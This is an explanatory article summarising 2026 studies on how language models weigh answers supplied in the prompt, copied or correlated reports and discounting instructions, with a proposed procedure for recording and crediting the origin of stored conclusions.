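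### What happens when a wrong answer is in the prompt

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measured how an answer in the prompt changes a model's own answer. The study ran more than ten million trials with twelve open-weight models in eight domains, including arithmetic, logic and genetics. The prompts attributed the supplied answers to a user or a tool, so the results are only indirect evidence about how a model treats its own earlier text.

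In their arithmetic tests, the effect of a slightly wrong answer depended on how well the model did without it. On questions models usually got right, the wrong answer reduced accuracy from 76% to 22% in one comparison and from 100% to 41% in another. On questions models almost never got right, it raised accuracy from 0.4% to 16%. A wrong conclusion in memory could therefore do the most damage on questions the model would now answer correctly from scratch.

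If the model either copies the supplied answer or ignores it, the two drops in accuracy correspond to carry-over rates of about 0.7 and 0.6. This assumption can't explain the improvement on hard questions, where a supplied number close to the correct answer must have helped the model find it.

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models use their ability to check an answer. They gave models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that each broke at least one rule. When they asked only whether a solution was valid and let the models work it out, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the bad solutions. When they showed the same models a bad solution and asked them to solve the puzzle, every model adopted it at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B rejected every bad solution when asked to check it, but adopted every one when asked to solve the puzzle.

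A review prompt should therefore ask whether the earlier answer is valid, and the system should act on that verdict. If the prompt instead asks the model to solve the problem again with the old answer in view, the model may not use its ability to check answers. Models that reason at length may do better. In physics and biology tests that allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, ten of the twelve models typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third of trials with the shortest reasoning and 21% of the time in the third with the longest.

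### How models combine a supplied answer with their own

Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a supplied answer with a simple law. Let q(v) be the probability that the model gives to answer v before it reads a message, and p(v) the probability afterwards. If the message proposes v, and y is any other answer, then

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)} = w\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)} + \varphi$$

Here w is the weight on the model's prior odds, and φ is the push the message gives v. Bayes' rule requires w = 1 and φ equal to the logarithm of the message's likelihood ratio. If w is below 1, the model gives its own earlier view too little weight.

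To measure w, the researchers recorded the model's probabilities for a range of wrong values before and after each value appeared in a message. They then estimated how much of the original difference in log odds remained. In nine models doing multi-step arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

Suppose a model favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1 as the answer to 4 × 28 + 15, and a tool reports 137. If the report favours 137 by a likelihood ratio of 10, Bayes' rule leaves the model favouring 127 by 2 to 1. With w = 0.4, the original odds shrink to about 3.3 to 1 before the report is counted, so the model ends up favouring 137, the wrong answer, by about 3 to 1.

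The weight also depended on the answer's apparent source, ranging from 0.30 to 0.85 for a user and from 0.00 to 0.44 for a tool. Many systems deliver saved notes as tool output, so a model may give an old note more authority than the same words from a user.

The correct φ for a message that contains the model's own earlier answer can be zero. If that answer was a random draw from q, q already reflects everything that produced it. The earlier answer should count as additional evidence only if the earlier pass had something the current one lacks, such as more time or a document that is no longer in the context.

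### Errors the model already favours

For each arithmetic question, Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer and supplied that answer to the model. The models adopted these answers between 65% and 99% of the time. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but adopted other wrong numbers of similar size only 6% of the time.

Some of this is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a message that supports an already favoured answer should leave that answer ahead. But the message itself may deserve very little weight. Suppose its source is right with probability r and, when wrong, gives this particular answer with probability ν. The likelihood ratio is then

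$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu}$$

For a source that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are spread evenly over 100 numbers, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/(0.2 × 0.01) = 400. If 60% of the source's mistakes are the number it reported, the ratio is only 0.8/(0.2 × 0.6) = 6.7. A copy of the same model is like the second source, so its report deserves the least weight for the answers that the model is most likely to accept.

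### Repeated messages

Under the law, each new message acts on odds that earlier messages already changed, so after n messages the weight on the model's original view is w^n. With w = 0.5, that weight would be 0.125 after three messages. A few saved notes could therefore almost erase what the model would have concluded from the question alone.

Kawada and Kellis tested sequences of two messages. When two different messages proposed the same answer, the second added less than it would have on its own, by between 39% and 71% of the first message's effect. Later messages also counted for more than earlier ones, as the law predicts.

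The law predicts this reduction even for independent messages, which should each have their full effect under Bayes' rule, so the reduction doesn't show that the models recognised dependence between the messages. The models did largely ignore a second, identical message. That helps keep a note repeated word for word from being counted twice, but a reworded note might still count as a new message.

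### Three reports from one source

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) presents an experiment in which the right weight for related reports can be calculated exactly, so a model's weighting can be checked against it. Each case has a hidden fact that is either true or false. Two sources each give three reports about it, and each report is right with probability 0.65.

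The researchers generated each case in three steps:

1. Draw the hidden fact, which is true with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
2. Give each source its own version of the fact, which is right with probability a.
3. Produce three reports from each source, each of which reverses the source's version with probability e.

A report is right if neither step introduces an error or if both do, so its reliability is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. The researchers kept this at 0.65 while varying the dependence δ, the correlation between whether two reports from one source are right. At δ = 0, the sources are always right and all the errors arise in the individual reports. At δ = 1, all three reports from a source repeat its version.

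If all three reports from one source say "true", their joint likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{a(1-e)^3+(1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3+a e^3}$$

One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. Dividing the logarithm of the three reports' joint likelihood ratio by the logarithm of 1.86 gives the number of independent reports equivalent to the three. The last column of the table shows the probability that the fact is true, given a prior of 0.5 and no evidence other than these three reports.

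| Dependence δ | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total worth in independent reports | Probability after three "true" reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The formula for the effective number of runs would give 1.88 at δ = 0.3 and 1.36 at δ = 0.6, both somewhat too high. If two of a source's three reports agree and the third contradicts them, the three together carry exactly the weight of one report at any dependence below 1, because the factor e(1 − e) appears in both the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels, leaving 0.65/0.35.

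A note copied from an earlier conclusion belongs in the last row of the table because it adds nothing to the original. Fresh runs on the same document usually belong in one of the middle rows. The first row covers reports that share a source label but have independent errors, such as separate readings from one well-calibrated instrument.

### When "count each source once" does harm

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The prompts stated the reliability, the dependence and which reports shared a source, so the models had enough information to calculate the right probability.

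Suppose the fact starts at even odds and all six reports say "true". If their errors are independent, the probability is 0.98, but counting each source once gives 0.78. At full dependence, 0.78 is correct and counting all six reports gives 0.98. An instruction to count each source once therefore discards good evidence in the first case and removes double counting in the second.

The researchers gave four proprietary models 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence, both with and without the instruction. They measured error as the squared distance between the stated probability and the exact one, which is the amount by which the expected Brier score exceeds its minimum.

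| Model | Error without the instruction, δ = 0 | Error with it, δ = 0 | Change in error from the instruction, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | None |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | −0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | −0.003 |

Opus and Sol already gave almost exactly the right probability without help. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly, so their answers took on the rule's error. At δ = 0, this added error was about a third of the lowest achievable Brier score on these cases.

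Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight. At full dependence, it treated three reports from one source as worth about 2.9 independent ones instead of 1. The instruction nearly eliminated this error. At δ = 0, where the three reports were worth three, the instruction made Haiku worse. It began to help somewhere between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6.

Luna often repeated the starting probability from the prompt. The instruction made it do so less often, which improved its answers at δ = 0. Even so, Luna matched the rule in only one of the 415 cases at δ = 0 where the rule's result differed from the starting probability. Its improvements at the other three levels were small enough to be due to chance.

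Shao and colleagues explain these results by splitting up the error. Let b be the exact probability, r the probability that the rule gives, and q the model's answer under the instruction. Then

$$E[(q-b)^2] = E[(r-b)^2] + E[(q-r)^2] + 2E[(q-r)(r-b)]$$

The first term is the rule's own error, and the second measures how far the model departs from the rule. The third is negative when those departures tend to bring the answer closer to the truth. For Luna at δ = 0, the three terms are 0.044, 0.034 and −0.013. They add up to 0.065, which is an improvement on the 0.079 Luna started with. A developer who checked only whether the models obeyed the instruction would have rated Opus and Sol best and Luna worst, even though Luna benefited most and Opus and Sol least.

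At δ = 0, giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its three reports, has an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.045 for using the earliest report. The researchers also tried a note saying that copies add nothing, that how much other reports from one source add depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting too much or too little. This note never noticeably worsened any of the four models' results, but at high dependence it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did.

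These results come from artificial cases that stated the probabilities. With full information, Opus and Sol both came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all 998 cases of a smaller exploratory test. When the researchers described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the numbers, Opus came that close in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the exact probability depended on the withheld numbers. In practice, a model rarely knows how dependent its sources are, so even one that calculates perfectly may need help.

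### Copied news reports

People also tend to treat related reports as independent. Enke and Zimmermann examine this mistake in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). News is a realistic test for language models because many articles are copies. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales studied a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

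They then asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, which the models could judge only from the reports. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims after one report, after three identical reprints from different outlets, and after the same reprints with a note that all three came from one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints and the note |
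|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation and practically ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overreacted to it. It accepted claims backed by one report 64% of the time, but with the note it accepted none of the claims backed by three reprints, even though three reprints of a story provide at least as much evidence as one report. It also rejected true claims about invented people. As in Shao and colleagues' experiment, following an instruction to discount evidence doesn't guarantee better judgment.

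Removing copies before the model sees them avoids this problem. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed each model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. The models' acceptance of copied lies fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of true claims fell by at most about 4 points on average. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to believe even a single report.

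The method works only if the system can recognise a copy. A standard text comparison found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A more successful test checked how many of an article's names, dates, numbers and quotations were missing from the earlier version. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

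An AI system can record the origin of its own notes when it writes them, so unlike a newsreader, it doesn't have to guess the origin later from their wording.

### Several papers on one medical trial

Copies add no evidence, but a second paper on the same clinical trial can contain new results without being an independent confirmation. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. In one case, the first paper reported that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, and the second was either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper on a separate trial.

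In three such cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 picked out the separate trial in all ten attempts per case. But when asked in a new prompt to assess the combined evidence, it wrongly marked the later paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts per case. It handled exact repeats correctly every time.

In two further cases, the researchers tried to prevent the mistake by including trial identifiers and telling the models to combine reports by trial. GPT-5.5's mistakes fell from four in five attempts to none in each case, and it still counted the separate trial as independent. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the mistake in every attempt. These five cases show that a model can recognise a common source yet fail to use that information. They are too few to show how often this happens, and repeated attempts at one case are not separate evidence.

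Unlike the instruction that harmed Opus and Sol, the instruction to group by trial kept every report in the analysis. It changed only what counted as a separate study, so the model could still use new details from a later paper.

### Recognising a common source and using it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports and found similar gaps. The widest gap concerned source reliability. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two track records didn't change its choices at all. GPT-6 Sol also identified the better source, but its choices followed the swap completely.

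To test whether models account for common sources, the researchers compared two speakers who passed on the same record with two speakers who each had a separate record. Separate records changed the share of choices by 75 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 59 for Qwen3.5-27B and 42 for GPT-6 Sol, so these models used the information. In another part of the test, which also varied track records and the quality of the evidence, the effect on GPT-6 Sol was less than one point. Whether a model accounts for a common source can therefore depend on what else is in the prompt.

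GPT-5.4's strong results are compatible with GPT-5.5's failures on medical papers. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios described who had observed what, but in the medical task the model had to notice that two papers with different titles came from one trial and apply that fact without a reminder.

The researchers also tested ways to make three Qwen models use information they already had. Restating the relevant facts made the two 27-billion-parameter models more sensitive to track records, by 25 and 9 points. Arranging the same facts in a structured record had no clear further effect on this measure, but it made both models about 10 points more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence increased sensitivity to track records by another 39 and 47 points. The 9-billion-parameter model hardly responded to track records under any condition, although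 the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports shared a source.

The disputed scenarios had no right answer, so they can't show whether greater sensitivity improved accuracy. But the results do suggest that a record of where each conclusion came from should come with a rule for using it.

### A procedure for stored conclusions

A system that reads its own conclusions back can keep the evidence separate from its repetitions as follows.

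1. **Record the origin.** Save each conclusion with the question, the model version, the documents it used and any earlier conclusions that were in the context. Note whether it came from a fresh run, a second pass or an outside check. A summary or reworded note should keep the record of the original.
2. **Trace conclusions to their sources.** Before combining several conclusions, the system should follow these records back and group those that share a run or a document. Code can do this more reliably than a model that has to infer the origins from the text.
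3. **Credit only what each conclusion adds.** A copied note adds nothing. A fresh run adds what the map from agreement to probability supports, and a second pass adds less, according to the measured carry-over rate. A new document or a calculation by a separate program can add much more, if its errors differ from those of the original run.
4. **Hide the earlier answer when checking it.** The system should run the question again without the old answer in the context, and then compare the two. If the model has to see the old answer, the prompt should ask only whether it is valid.
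5. **Test any discounting instruction on labelled cases.** Run the same questions with and without the instruction, and score both sets of probabilities. If q₀ is the probability without the instruction, q₁ the probability with it, and z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the average gain is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(q_{0,i}-z_i)^2-(q_{1,i}-z_i)^2\right]$$

Shao and colleagues recommend adopting the instruction only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above a margin that covers the instruction's extra cost. The labelled cases should include copies, partly dependent reports and independent reports in roughly the proportions the system will encounter, because the same instruction can improve performance on one kind and hurt performance on another.

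Detecting a small gain requires many labelled cases. Suppose the right probability is typically 0.75 and the instruction changes the stated one by 0.2. Random variation in the outcomes alone then gives each case's gain a standard deviation of about 0.17. An average gain of 0.04 needs about 75 cases to be twice its standard error, and a gain of 0.01 needs about 1,200. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model or the prompt, because an instruction that helped the old model may make a newer one less accurate if the newer one already weighs the reports correctly.
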